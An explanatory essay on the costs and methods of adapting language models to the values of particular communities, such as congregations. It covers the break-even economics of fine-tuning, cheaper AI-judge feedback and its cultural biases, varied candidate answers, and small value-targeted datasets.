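Even a group with a willing vendor has to spread the cost over enough people. Suppose N members would each pay v dollars a year for an adapted model, and serving each of them costs s dollars a year. If the fixed cost is F, adaptation pays for itself within a year only if

N(v − s) ≥ F

Each member contributes v − s towards the fixed cost F, so the group needs at least F/(v − s) members. With F = $60,000, v = $20 and s = $5, each member contributes $15 and the group needs at least 4,000 members. With F = $6,000, it needs at least 400.

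Both fixed costs are plausible. The larger one would cover three annotators for each of 10,000 comparisons, about $42,000 at the earlier prices, and leave $18,000 for preparation, training and testing. The smaller one is slightly below the $6,800 that 2,000 comparisons and two weeks of a staff member's time would cost.

The next table keeps s at $5 and shows how many members a group needs for different fixed costs and different values of v.

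| Fixed cost | v = $8 | v = $20 | v = $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 134 |
| $60,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 1,334 |
| $500,000 | 166,667 | 33,334 | 11,112 |

The number of members a group needs is very sensitive to v when v is close to s. If v falls from $20 to $8, the group needs five times as many members. Here v is how much more members would pay for the adapted model than for the best alternative, which may be a free chatbot with a good system prompt. If a prompt already makes the chatbot console people from within their faith, an adapter may be worth very little to them.

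N counts only the people who would pay, so the group may need to be much larger. If only a quarter of a congregation would pay to use the model, getting 4,000 paying members takes a congregation of 16,000. Members who pay for two years instead of one contribute twice as much, which halves the required number, provided that the group doesn't have to repeat the training when a better base model comes out.

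A commercial seller also usually has to charge everyone the same price, a problem the economist Michael Spence analyzed in the 1970s. Suppose 1,000 devout members would each pay $55 a year for the adapted model, 3,000 others would each pay $10, and serving each user costs $5. After serving costs, the model is worth $50,000 to the first group and $15,000 to the second, for a total of $65,000, which is more than its fixed cost of $60,000. But at $55 only the devout members buy, and the seller collects $50,000 after serving costs. At $10 everyone buys, and it collects $20,000. No single price covers the fixed cost. A congregation that funds the model from voluntary donations might cover it, because people who care more can give more.

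### When other people's tastes decide what is on offer

When fixed costs are high, what a person can buy depends on how many others want the same thing. Waldfogel (2003), in *Preference Externalities*, measured this in 246 American radio markets. A station costs about the same to run whether it has 1,000 listeners or 100,000, so a larger city can support more stations. Listeners benefit when people with similar tastes move in, because a larger audience attracts stations that suit them.

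Waldfogel also found that Black and white listeners mostly chose different stations, as did Hispanic and non-Hispanic listeners. A larger Black population led to more programming aimed at Black listeners, and more of them tuned in. A larger white population did little for them and may have harmed them somewhat. A Black listener in a city with few other Black residents therefore had less to listen to than one with identical tastes in a city with many. George and Waldfogel (2003) found a similar division in daily newspapers, where most cities have only one or two titles and an editor has to decide whose interests come first.

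These results come from a fixed cost that does not depend on the number of users, and adapted models have the same kind of cost. A lab's standard model is closer to the newspaper case, since one product has to serve people who disagree. In the earlier grief example, a pool with equal numbers from the devout and secular communities leaned slightly towards the religious answer. With 300 secular annotators and 100 devout ones, the religious answer's share falls to 42.5%, and training on the pool would push the model towards the secular answer. The model would then suit the devout community less because the secular community is larger, even though the devout community's views haven't changed.

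Distance matters much less for AI than for radio. A station in the 1990s could serve only listeners within reach of its signal, while an adapted model can serve a scattered community anywhere with an internet connection. A few hundred members of a small church in each of twenty countries might together reach the 4,000 in the example. Sinai and Waldfogel (2004), in *Geography and the Internet*, found signs that people used the early internet to overcome local isolation. Relative to white Americans, Black Americans were more likely to go online where they made up a smaller share of the local population.

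But members in different countries may not share a language or agree on much outside doctrine. Radio researchers could infer tastes from what people chose to listen to, but no one yet has comparable records of communities choosing among models with different values. Many people may care less about a model's values than about its price and ability. If so, v is low even in large communities, and a lack of adapted models would reflect weak demand as well as high costs.

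### Data that several groups could use

Like a radio signal, a dataset can also be used by one person without leaving less for anyone else. Economists call such goods nonrival. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, use self-driving cars as an example. If every carmaker learned from the others' vehicle records, all the cars would become safer. But a company that fears losing business to a competitor keeps its records to itself, so society gets much less from the data than it could.

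Their model compares different owners of the data. If companies own it, they share too little of it and give too little weight to customers' privacy. If customers own it, they can sell the same records to several companies while holding back what they consider private. In the model, customer ownership comes close to the best possible outcome, and a ban on selling data does much worse.

The argument applies strongly to preference data that already exist. Suppose ten congregations of 400 people hold the same views, and each needs a model with a fixed cost of $60,000. At $15 a member, each congregation can contribute $6,000, so they can just afford one model if they pool their money. If every contract forbids sharing, the ten would have to spend $600,000 to get what one purchase could have given them all. Congregations also have less reason than carmakers to keep data to themselves, because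 a church loses nothing when another church of the same faith consoles its members better, and may welcome it.

The economic model fits less well before anyone has collected the data. Driving records are a by-product of trips people would make anyway, but comparisons exist only if someone pays for them or volunteers the time. A congregation that expects to copy another's dataset for free therefore has a reason to wait, and if all ten wait, none gets the AI model. Free copying makes the best use of an existing dataset but weakens the incentive to create the next one. This is the usual argument for paying for such goods jointly or from taxes.

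Some of what an adapted model needs is rival: an hour of an annotator's or graphics processor's time spent on one project can't be spent on another. Even a dataset that everyone can copy won't be useful to everyone. A secular charity gains little from a church's comparisons about prayer, though it might use the same prompts and collect its own judgements. Communities that disagree could share prompts and instructions, but judgements would be worth sharing only among communities that mostly agree.

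### What one member's answers reveal about the others

Members of a community often give similar answers, so each extra answer is worth less to a buyer. Suppose 70% of a congregation prefers the religious answer, and a buyer estimates that share from a random sample. With 100 people, the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true share, is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or 4.6 percentage points. Judgements from another 100 people would cost as much as the first 100 but reduce the standard error only to 3.2 points.

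*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models the price of personal data when people value their privacy and a platform pays them for information. Anyone who sells their data also reveals something about people who resemble them. Once the platform can guess most of what a person would have kept private, that person loses little by selling the rest and accepts a low price. Prices fall, and because each seller ignores the harm to others, people share more data than is good for them as a group.

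*The Economics of Social Data* (2022), by Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, models a company that buys information from consumers and resells it to businesses. Because one consumer's answers help predict another's, the company can pay each consumer very little. As the number of consumers grows, it can capture the whole value of the information.

The assumption about similarity fits preference data well. If 50 members of a closed religious community sell their judgements on marriage and politics, the buyer also learns a good deal about the hundreds who refused. The buyer could use that information for political advertising as easily as for training a chatbot. The community's leaders might reasonably want a say in how the dataset is used, even if every annotator has consented.

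The account of prices fits the market for preference data poorly because vendors pay annotators for their time. Someone who spends three minutes comparing two answers about grief is paid for three minutes, whether or not the buyer could have predicted the choice. Similar preferences therefore probably don't lower hourly pay much. They do reduce the number of judgements worth buying, which helps a small group with a small budget.

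Sharing data may also have the opposite effect on other people from the one in these economic models. When a member's comparisons improve a model that the whole congregation uses, everyone else gains without doing any work, so each member would prefer that somebody else compare the answers. Acemoglu and colleagues worry that people will share too much data with a platform that uses it against them, but a congregation building a model for itself is more likely to have too few volunteers.

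### Bargaining between a lab and a specialist

The discussion so far has left out the lab that builds the model. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2024) treats adaptation as a bargain between a generalist, who builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, who adapts it to a particular field. They first agree how to split the revenue. The generalist then decides how good to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. Each pays for its own work, and the total revenue depends on the model's final quality.

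The paper predicts what they will do by working backwards. It first calculates how much the specialist would invest for any given model and split, then how good a model the generalist would build in anticipation, and finally which splits the two could agree on.

The revenue split affects how much each side invests. Suppose the generalist brings the model to quality q at a cost of q², and the specialist raises it by x at a cost of x². Revenue equals the final quality, q + x, and the generalist receives a share d of it. The specialist earns (1 − d)(q + x) − x², which is highest when x = (1 − d)/2. The generalist earns d(q + x) − q², which is highest when q = d/2. If either side takes all the revenue, the other invests nothing and their combined profit is 0.25. With an even split, both invest and their combined profit rises to 0.375.

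A specialist may earn more by giving the generalist part of the revenue, because the generalist then has a reason to build a better model. If improving the model costs the specialist five times as much, 5x² instead of x², the specialist profits most by giving the generalist about 44% of the revenue. It then earns 0.14, compared with 0.05 if it keeps everything. Laufer and colleagues show that both sides can contribute under a broad class of costs and revenues, including cases where one firm's costs are much higher than the other's.

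According to the paper, when one generalist deals with many specialists, each specialist either contributes by improving the model, free-rides by using it as it comes, or abstains from using it. Group size helps explain which. Suppose revenue is N times the final quality, where N is the number of members, and the specialist's cost is still x². The best improvement is then N(1 − d)/2, and the specialist's gain from making it is N²(1 − d)²/4. A group half the size makes half the improvement and gets only a quarter of the gain. If instructions and testing add a fixed cost, small groups will tend to free-ride.

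The sequence of decisions matches practice, since labs release models that others then adapt. But the game measures quality on a single scale, and any improvement by the lab helps the specialist. A single scale doesn't suit values, because a lab can make its model more capable while training it to give more secular answers, and a devout community would then have to change the model more than before. The earlier comparison of models with the World Values Survey also suggests that a community can't rely on general progress to bring a model closer to its views.

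The bargaining is also unrealistic for small groups. A congregation earns no revenue from consoling its members, so it has nothing to split, and 400 people can't negotiate with OpenAI. They can accept the posted terms or look elsewhere. With an open-weight model, there is usually no revenue to share. In the simple version of the game, a generalist who receives nothing builds nothing, but companies release open-weight models anyway, for reasons that have little to do with any one community's payments. The congregation can therefore take the model's quality as given and decide based on whether N(v − s) covers F. The quickest way to improve that balance is to lower F by replacing some of the human annotators.

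## How far can AI feedback cut the cost?

A group can replace most of its annotators with a language model, called a judge, that reads two answers and picks one. These comparisons are known as AI feedback and cost a cent or two each. In the earlier example of a $60,000 project, about $42,000 paid for three people to judge each of 10,000 pairs of answers. AI feedback cuts that to between $100 and $200, and the number of members needed to cover the fixed cost falls from 4,000 to about 1,200. The saving is only worthwhile if the judge picks the answers the members would have picked, and most of the evidence for AI feedback comes from tasks where values hardly matter.

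### How a model makes comparisons

Researchers at Anthropic introduced AI feedback in the 2022 paper *Constitutional AI*. To make a chatbot less harmful, they had a model compare answers against written principles, while people still judged which answers were more helpful. In 2023 Lee and colleagues at Google trained some models on human comparisons and others on the same number of AI comparisons, and the two groups performed about equally well. This result reveals little about value for money because AI comparisons are much cheaper, so Banerjee and colleagues compared the two at equal cost.

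To produce prompts, they gave a small language model a randomly chosen description of an imaginary person and had it write what that person might ask a chatbot. The descriptions added variety, but the model still reused a few stock openings, so the researchers deleted conversations that repeated common phrases. This and other cleaning removed about half of what the model wrote. The same model then answered each prompt twice, with different random choices of words, to give two answers to compare.

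A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, judged each pair of answers. It read the conversation, picked the more helpful and honest answer, and gave its reasons. Judges can favor an answer because of its position, so the researchers ran the judge 32 times on each pair, shuffled the order of the answers, and kept the one with the most votes. They dropped ties, which made up less than 1% of the pairs.

The 105,128 finished pairs of chatbot answers cost $1,068, or about one cent each. A second set of 109,639 pairs of summaries cost $2,124, or about two cents each. Judging accounted for more than 98% of the cost, mostly because each pair received 32 votes. A single vote on a pair of chatbot answers cost about 0.03 cents, so a group that used only two votes, one with the answers in each order, would pay less than a tenth of a cent per pair.

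An independent estimate gives a similar price. In *The Economics of Alignment*, Sarr (2025) estimated the cost of repeating a Meta project in which a much larger model judged its own answers. Generating and judging 10,906 pairs would cost $144, or 1.3 cents per pair.

Neither price includes the staff time needed to run the process. If preparation costs $4,000, as in the earlier example, 2,000 comparisons cost about $4,020 with AI feedback and $6,800 with human annotators at the low price, a saving of 41%. With 10,000 comparisons, the saving rises to 77%. Small projects save the least because preparation makes up most of their cost.

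### What the same budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues trained three open-weight models with 7–8 billion weights each: Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They trained adapters first on the preferred answers and then, using DPO, on the preference pairs. The two tasks were answering requests helpfully and summarizing Reddit posts. They measured win rate, the share of 2,048 test prompts on which another model, gpt-oss-20b, rated the trained model's answer above a reference answer.

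The budgets ran from $100 to $1,000. For helpfulness, $100 bought 76 human comparisons or about 9,800 AI ones. At every budget, AI feedback did at least as well as human data. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which win rates leveled off or fell. When the budget rose to $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

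Human data became competitive only when the researchers increased the budget to $13,000, enough for 10,000 comparisons. On helpfulness, it beat the best result from AI feedback for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summaries, it still trailed AI feedback for all three models. Llama, for instance, reached 59% with human data and 72% with AI feedback.

Training on a small amount of human data could make the model worse. Qwen won 41% of the summary comparisons before any training and only 20% after training on 230 human comparisons. It took about 6,000 comparisons, at a cost of $7,800, to return to its original win rate. The researchers suspect that training on very little data damages an ability the model already has, and that improving on that ability takes more data. A congregation that can collect only a few hundred judgements runs the same risk if it trains a model on them directly.

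Combining human and AI data did not help either. The researchers spent 95–99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on AI data, and the average result never beat the better source alone. AI comparisons are so cheap that 5% of the budget bought several times as many as the 95% spent on human comparisons, so the AI data might have outweighed the human data. But when 99% of the helpfulness budget went to human data, the two kinds of comparisons were nearly equal in number, and the mixture still did no better.

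The quality of the human data varied too. One dataset consisted of preferences inferred from Reddit comment scores, and training on it made all three models less helpful. Forum votes depend on a comment's humor and visibility as well as the quality of its advice. A community that used the "likes" on its own message board as free preference data would probably have the same problem.

The test favored AI feedback in some ways. The AI conversations imitated the format and length of the helpfulness test's source dataset, while the best human dataset contained much longer texts. Format can't fully explain the result, though, because human comparisons from the same source as the test also failed to beat AI feedback at any shared budget. A model also did the scoring. Two of the researchers checked it on 50 pairs per task and agreed with it on 66–78% of pairs, about as often as they agreed with each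 other. With so few pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about six points.

The larger problem for a community is that neither task depends much on values. For helpfulness, the scoring model was instructed to produce "the ranking that the majority of humans would give". A model that consoled grieving Muslims only in secular terms could still score well.

### A judge's own leanings

A model trained on AI feedback learns to write what the AI judge prefers. *Jury Duty* (2026) warns that if the judge favors one culture's idea of a good answer, that bias passes into the next round of training. The study looked at judges that handle both images and text, but the same reasoning applies to comparisons of text alone.

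Taking the majority of many votes can strengthen an AI judge's lean. Suppose the judge has a 70% chance of picking the secular reply each time it compares a religious and a secular reply to a grieving user. The majority of 32 votes will then be secular about 99% of the time. If a hundred people with the same split of opinion each judged one pair, about 30 of their choices would be religious.

AI judges also favor some styles over others. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five AI judges with two people on the same 30 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair used markdown, the symbols that produce headings and bullet points. The people chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it almost every time. The sample is small, but the gap is very wide. A congregation that relied on such a judge could end up with a model that uses bullet points even when replying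 to someone who is grieving.

Preference data can depend on which model judges the answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that one of them, from Skywork, lacked the others' bias about answer length. Using several judges at once may help less than a buyer would hope, because AI judges tend to make the same choices. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), six models and three Chinese doctoral students judged 300 pairs of answers in Chinese. The models agreed with one another on about 90–96% of the pairs, but with the students on only 74–90%.

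The students agreed with one another 77–80% of the time, so the models did well by that standard. Jin and colleagues' scoring criteria were relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, on which people with different values can agree. Chinese also has plenty of training text.

### Judges tested against particular groups

Studies of whose judgements a model reproduces have been less encouraging. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 open-weight models with 971 annotators who had rated how polite, intimate or offensive short English texts were. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how closely its ratings matched the spread of ratings within a demographic group. When the models were not told whose view to take, their ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators.

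Telling the judge whose views to adopt backfired for models tuned to follow instructions, the kind a group would normally use. Asking them to answer as a Black annotator lowered their match with Black annotators by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The models seem to have applied a stereotype. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost identical to the average, yet asking the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039.

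The study used ratings of single texts, so the effect may be larger or smaller for comparisons between answers. Still, an AI judge told to answer as a devout Catholic might rate replies higher for sending every user to a priest, even if parishioners would not. A written account of what members prefer and why would probably work better than a label like "devout Catholic", but the group would need to test that too.

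National differences cause similar trouble. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) showed short dialogues to 60 people, five in each of 12 countries, and asked whether the AI had displayed faults such as stereotyping or political bias. The most common answer was the same in every country for only one of 11 questions, and for four questions it was yes in some countries and no in others. Their chosen AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had three possible answers to choose from and matched the human majority 68% of the time. Judges did better in countries where the annotators agreed with one another, so some of their apparent errors probably reflect disagreement within a country. With five people per country, one person can also change the majority.

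*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges against 19 people from five African communities. The participants read illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes and rated how well each one fit the community, from 0 to 100. The judges' scores followed the participants' closely for the Luo of Kenya, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.89, and fairly closely for the Hausa of Nigeria, at 0.67 to 0.80. For the amaXhosa of South Africa, no judge's scores had a statistically significant correlation with the participants'. For the Xichangana community in Mozambique, the judges scored the stories 35–45 points too high.

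A judge that scores everything too high can still produce good preference data, because the error cancels out if it overrates both answers equally. But if its scores are unrelated to the community's, its choices may be little better than chance. The study covered about 40 stories per community, so it could have missed a weak correlation, but a group would need a stronger one before relying on the judge to label thousands of pairs.

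Few researchers have run such checks in smaller languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched a large archive of language research and found 650 papers that mentioned model judges. Only 33 of them used judges to evaluate text in multilingual work or in languages with little data. The results of those 33 papers were inconsistent, and many of the papers relied on a single judge and trusted it too readily.

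### Using people to guide the judge

A group can keep most of the savings from AI feedback and still have its members' judgements shape the data. Liu and colleagues did this on a large scale when they built the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models. People first carefully labeled a small set of pairs, and language models labeled a larger set. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels, then tested it on the human-labeled pairs to see where it went wrong.

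For each mistake, the team searched a pool of unchecked pairs for up to eight similar ones and had the language models label them. Before each judgement, the team showed the models similar pairs and the choices people had made. The team ran this cycle eight times and gathered about a million pairs. The reward models and language models then sorted through tens of millions more without further human help.

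The researchers ran several versions of the first cycle to find out which parts mattered. Filtering the data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labeled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with showing them none.

How much the human annotators helped also depended on how well they were prepared. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. Adding notes on what the user wanted increased the gain to 1.1 points, and full instructions with search engines and other tools increased it to 3.2. A group that skimps on instructions to save money could lose most of the benefit of its members' time.

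AI feedback alone did much better in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment than in Liu and colleagues', probably because Banerjee's team trained base models, which still had a lot to learn that any competent judge could teach. Liu's team started with a reward model that was already good. They also used human labels to correct and guide the AI labels, whereas Banerjee's team combined both kinds in one training set.

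The Skywork tests used benchmarks of general quality, so they don't show that the method would capture a congregation's views on grief. But the method does give the judge examples of what members actually chose instead of a label such as "Catholic". Occhipinti and colleagues cite research in which people's past annotations predicted their judgements better than their demographic group did. There is also some evidence that reward models can learn the preferences of smaller groups. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method for cultural subgroups in seven countries, which improved reward models for minority groups by up to 7 points and needed less data than ordinary fine-tuning.

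A congregation could try a simple version in which three members label each of 1,000 pairs, which costs about $4,220 at the earlier prices. Half of the pairs serve as examples for the AI judge, and the congregation uses the other half to test it. If the judge agrees with the members' majority on 80% of the 500 test pairs, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell whether the judge agrees with the members about as often as they agree with one another.

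If the judge passes, it labels another 9,000 pairs. Putting eight examples in every prompt would roughly triple the price to three cents a pair, for a total of $270. The dataset then costs about $4,500 instead of $42,000. With another $18,000 for everything else, the project needs about 1,500 members instead of 4,000. If the judge fails, the congregation has avoided training on bad data and still has 1,000 comparisons made by its own members.

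### Expensive judges and restrictive licenses

All these savings depend on a cheap judge. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of labeling opinions in sentences from German restaurant reviews. Three crowdworkers cost £0.41 (about $0.55) per sentence. A model on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most a quarter of a cent, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about $0.36.

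Having an expensive AI judge vote repeatedly on each comparison can cost more than using people. Donhauser and colleagues list GPT-5.2 Pro at $21 per million tokens read and $168 per million written. If it used as many tokens as Banerjee and colleagues' judge did, a single vote on a pair of chatbot answers would cost about seven cents and 32 votes would cost about $2.27, compared with $1.30 for a human comparison.

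An expensive AI judge may not agree with people much more than a cheap one does. In Ayad and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with people most often, scoring 0.633 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but it was too expensive for their main experiment. The much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.631. A group would do better to test a few cheap judges on its own members' choices before paying for an expensive one.

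Labs' terms may also restrict using their models' outputs to train other models, so a group should read them before it generates any data. Open-weight judges also have licenses, but these are often permissive, and the license for Banerjee and colleagues' judge allows commercial use. However, they generated prompts from descriptions of imaginary people that are licensed only for non-commercial use, and they plan to release their own dataset under the same license. A congregation that charges for its model might therefore have to write its own descriptions, which would also bring the prompts closer to what its members ask.

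## How much data does it take to change a model's values?

Buying more comparisons won't change a model's values if the answers being compared all take the same side, because annotators can then choose between them only on other grounds, such as style. The number of comparisons a group needs therefore depends on how much the answers differ, though some methods need none.

### When every answer takes the same side

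Before collecting the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues measured how common this problem is. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother or for a funny wedding toast, and chose among four short answers to each. One answer was the standard response from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, two reflected opposite ends of a scale of values, and one fell in between.

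Most of the prompts used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as autonomy and tolerance of diversity.

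People's choices covered a wide range on both scales. The researchers then had 21 models write their own answers to the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place those answers on the scales. In English, nearly all the models scored as secular and self-expressive, and their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

That figure probably understates the models' popularity. It leaves out every case in which a participant chose Llama's standard answer, which happened 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. Even so, many people chose traditional or survival answers when those were available, and models seldom offer them. When a model answered the same prompt four times separately, only 15% of the sets of answers contained a traditional one and 30% a survival one. Making the model's choice of words more random did not reliably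 widen the range of values.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether training could overcome this. They took about 5,500 prompts from the PRISM dataset, each with four candidate answers, and had an AI judge pick the answer closest to a target value. They trained two Llama models on these choices and compared each with its original version on 608 new prompts. A win rate of 50% means no change.

DPO training towards traditional values produced win rates of 49% and 50% when the candidates came from a single model. PRISM's original candidates, which came from 21 models, raised these rates only to 56% and 53%. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning and a form of reinforcement learning. The best win rates from any method with ordinary candidates were 62% for traditional values and 65% for survival values.

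The training failed mainly because the candidates were too alike. A faulty idea of what counts as traditional can't explain this, because the same judge labeled the training data and scored the results. The judge was also probably more consistent than a few hundred members of a congregation would be.

### Asking for four different answers

The remedy is a change to the prompt, which costs almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues asked a model once for four responses "that represent diverse values", instead of asking it the same question four times. The model writes each answer with the previous ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. Although the instruction does not mention religion or security, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

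Using varied candidates reduces the number of human judgements a buyer needs. At the earlier low price of $1.41 per choice, a buyer would pay about $9.40 for each choice that included a traditional answer with ordinary candidates, but $2.35 with varied ones.

Training on the varied candidates raised DPO's win rates to 81% and 82% for traditional values, and to 81% and 85% for survival values. One model asked for varied answers was a better source of candidates than 21 models answering independently.

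The evidence covers broad directions such as "more traditional", and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they would like to see the method work on other kinds of preference. Four varied answers to a question about grief might include a vaguely spiritual one but none that a Quaker or a Shia Muslim would recognize as their own view. A community could address this by describing the positions it wants to compare or having a member write one of the answers.

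Training can also change a model so much that it stops writing sensible text. When the larger Llama model was trained towards self-expression values, it began counting upwards or repeating itself until the researchers tightened the setting that keeps a model close to its starting version.

Zhang and colleagues then collected the Community Alignment dataset using varied candidate responses. It contains 233,319 comparisons, against 27,172 in PRISM, and had 3,603 annotators. The researchers supplied some prompts, and annotators wrote others about things that mattered to them, such as work, religion or family. Each conversation ran for two to four turns.

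The size of the dataset is weak evidence of how much data a group needs, because the training tests used PRISM prompts. The dataset is useful to a small group mainly because anyone can download it. But the annotators had to read instructions in English, and about three quarters of them were college graduates. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. A congregation of elderly Hindi speakers would find few people like its members in the data.

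### Eighty written answers

A group can also skip comparisons and write the answers it wants. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), two researchers working at OpenAI, tried this on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They first set out positions on eight sensitive topics, including health, relationships and terrorism, guided by US law and international human rights law. They then wrote 80 questions, 70 on broad subjects such as science and history and ten on topics that the model had handled badly. A professional writer composed answers of 40 to 340 words.

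The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the 80 examples. Human raters then scored, from 1 to 5, how well each model's answers to 40 test questions matched the positions. Scores improved on every topic, most for the largest models, but some gains were small. The average rose from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism and from 2.98 to 3.40 on sexual activity. One question was whether terrorist attacks can be justified. The original model's answer was yes, while the fine-tuned model's answer was that there were no moral grounds for them.

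The change carried over to new questions, since 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training data. But they were all single questions in the same format as the training examples. GPT-3 was also a base model, so the examples taught it to answer questions calmly as well as to hold certain positions. Models trained on passages from books and encyclopedias improved less, so good prose alone doesn't explain the gain. Those passages weren't answers to questions, though, so part of the gain may come from learning the question-and-answer format. A present-day chatbot already knows that format and might change less.

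Solaiman and Dennison put the minimum at about 60 examples. They based that figure on when punctuation, answer length and success in answering the question stopped improving, not on changes in the model's values. They also suspected that the model was drawing on views already common in its training text. If so, 80 examples may be too few for a community whose beliefs seldom appear in print.

*The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) describes the process as taking a lot of labor, time and money. But the cost looks manageable for a single community. If a staff member paid $50 an hour spends an hour on each answer, 80 answers cost $4,000. Getting the community's members to agree on the positions the answers take may be harder.

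### A country's name in the prompt

The cheapest method is to tell the model whose values to express, which requires no examples. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) asked five OpenAI models ten questions from international values surveys. They first told each model to answer as an average human being, then as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. They plotted each set of answers on Inglehart and Welzel's two scales and measured its distance from the country's real position.

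Naming the country cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57, which is still about the distance between the model's default position and Uruguay's. It brought the answers closer for 71% of countries with GPT-4o and for 78–81% with the two other GPT-4 models. The distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, which GPT-4o had matched almost exactly by default, and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan. A label can push a model towards a stereotype, as it did with the AI judges told to answer as women or as Black annotators.

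All of these results come from ten survey questions, and Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Röttger and colleagues in which the values in models' survey answers often differed from those in their open-ended writing. A model told to answer as a Jordanian might rate God as very important on a questionnaire and still give a bereaved Jordanian a secular reply.

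A group can strengthen the prompt by adding examples of answers it likes. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ten prompts and preferred answers chosen from varied candidates. On new prompts, the examples gave win rates of 77% and 86% for self-expression values, but only 53% and 59% for traditional values and 43% and 53% for survival values. A devout community would probably have to train the model to get a large change.

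### Training on survey answers

Surveys are a cheap source of training data because someone has already paid to ask the questions. In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) paired each of 50 World Values Survey questions with the typical answer in a given culture. They had GPT-4 reword the questions while keeping the answers the same, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 separately for nine cultures at $6 each.

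The 50 original questions alone helped on some tests and hurt on others. Adding up to 500 rewordings improved most results, but adding 1,000 lowered performance on every task. Rewording a question only gives the model more practice with the same 50 opinions.

Li and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models scored 8.1% higher than GPT-3.5. But most of the tests measured how well the models detected things like hate speech, abuse and spam, and a model can get better at spotting Turkish spam without moving closer to Turkish values.

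In a smaller but more relevant test, the researchers had GPT-4 write 65 open-ended questions on the same seven topics as the training data, and Google's Gemini Pro compared the models' answers. The fine-tuned models did better than GPT-3.5 for every culture except the Turkish one. But the American model led by 49 percentage points and the Arabic model by only 22, even though Tao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's values were much further from Jordan's than from those of Western countries. Something besides values probably affected the results. Li and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 tended to set out several perspectives and urge respect, while their models gave clear opinions, and Gemini may have rated direct answers higher.

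Other projects have tested their models on the kind of question they trained for. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) used 44 World Values Survey questions per culture, from the category that best matched its generated training data. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) drew on 260 questions from the same survey. High scores on such tests show a model can reproduce a country's survey answers. A community would learn more by testing a model on 50 messages its members might send, most of which won't mention values.

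### Ten choices from each person

Some recent methods need very little data from each new person because they reuse what they have learned from others. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes one that starts with a large dataset recording who made each comparison. From this it learns a few scoring functions that together capture the main ways in which people's preferences differ. A person's own reward model is a weighted sum of those functions:

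R = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

The functions v stay fixed, so the system only has to estimate the weights w for each new person. In practice the functions don't come with clear labels, but suppose that v₁ rewards religious comfort and v₂ rewards practical advice. A prayer scores 2 on v₁ and 0 on v₂, while a list of things to do scores 0 on v₁ and 1.5 on v₂. Someone with weights of 1 and 0.5 gives the prayer a total of 2 and the list 0.75, so they prefer the prayer. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 1 gives the prayer 0.4 and the list 1.5, so they prefer the list.

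Freedman cites 2025 work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate one person's weights. A congregation could therefore fit weights for 100 members with 1,000 comparisons, for about $1,410 at the low price.

This method still needs a large dataset at the start, and varied candidate answers matter as much there as they do in ordinary training. If the answers never differed on religion, none of the functions will measure religion, and no choice of weights can add it.

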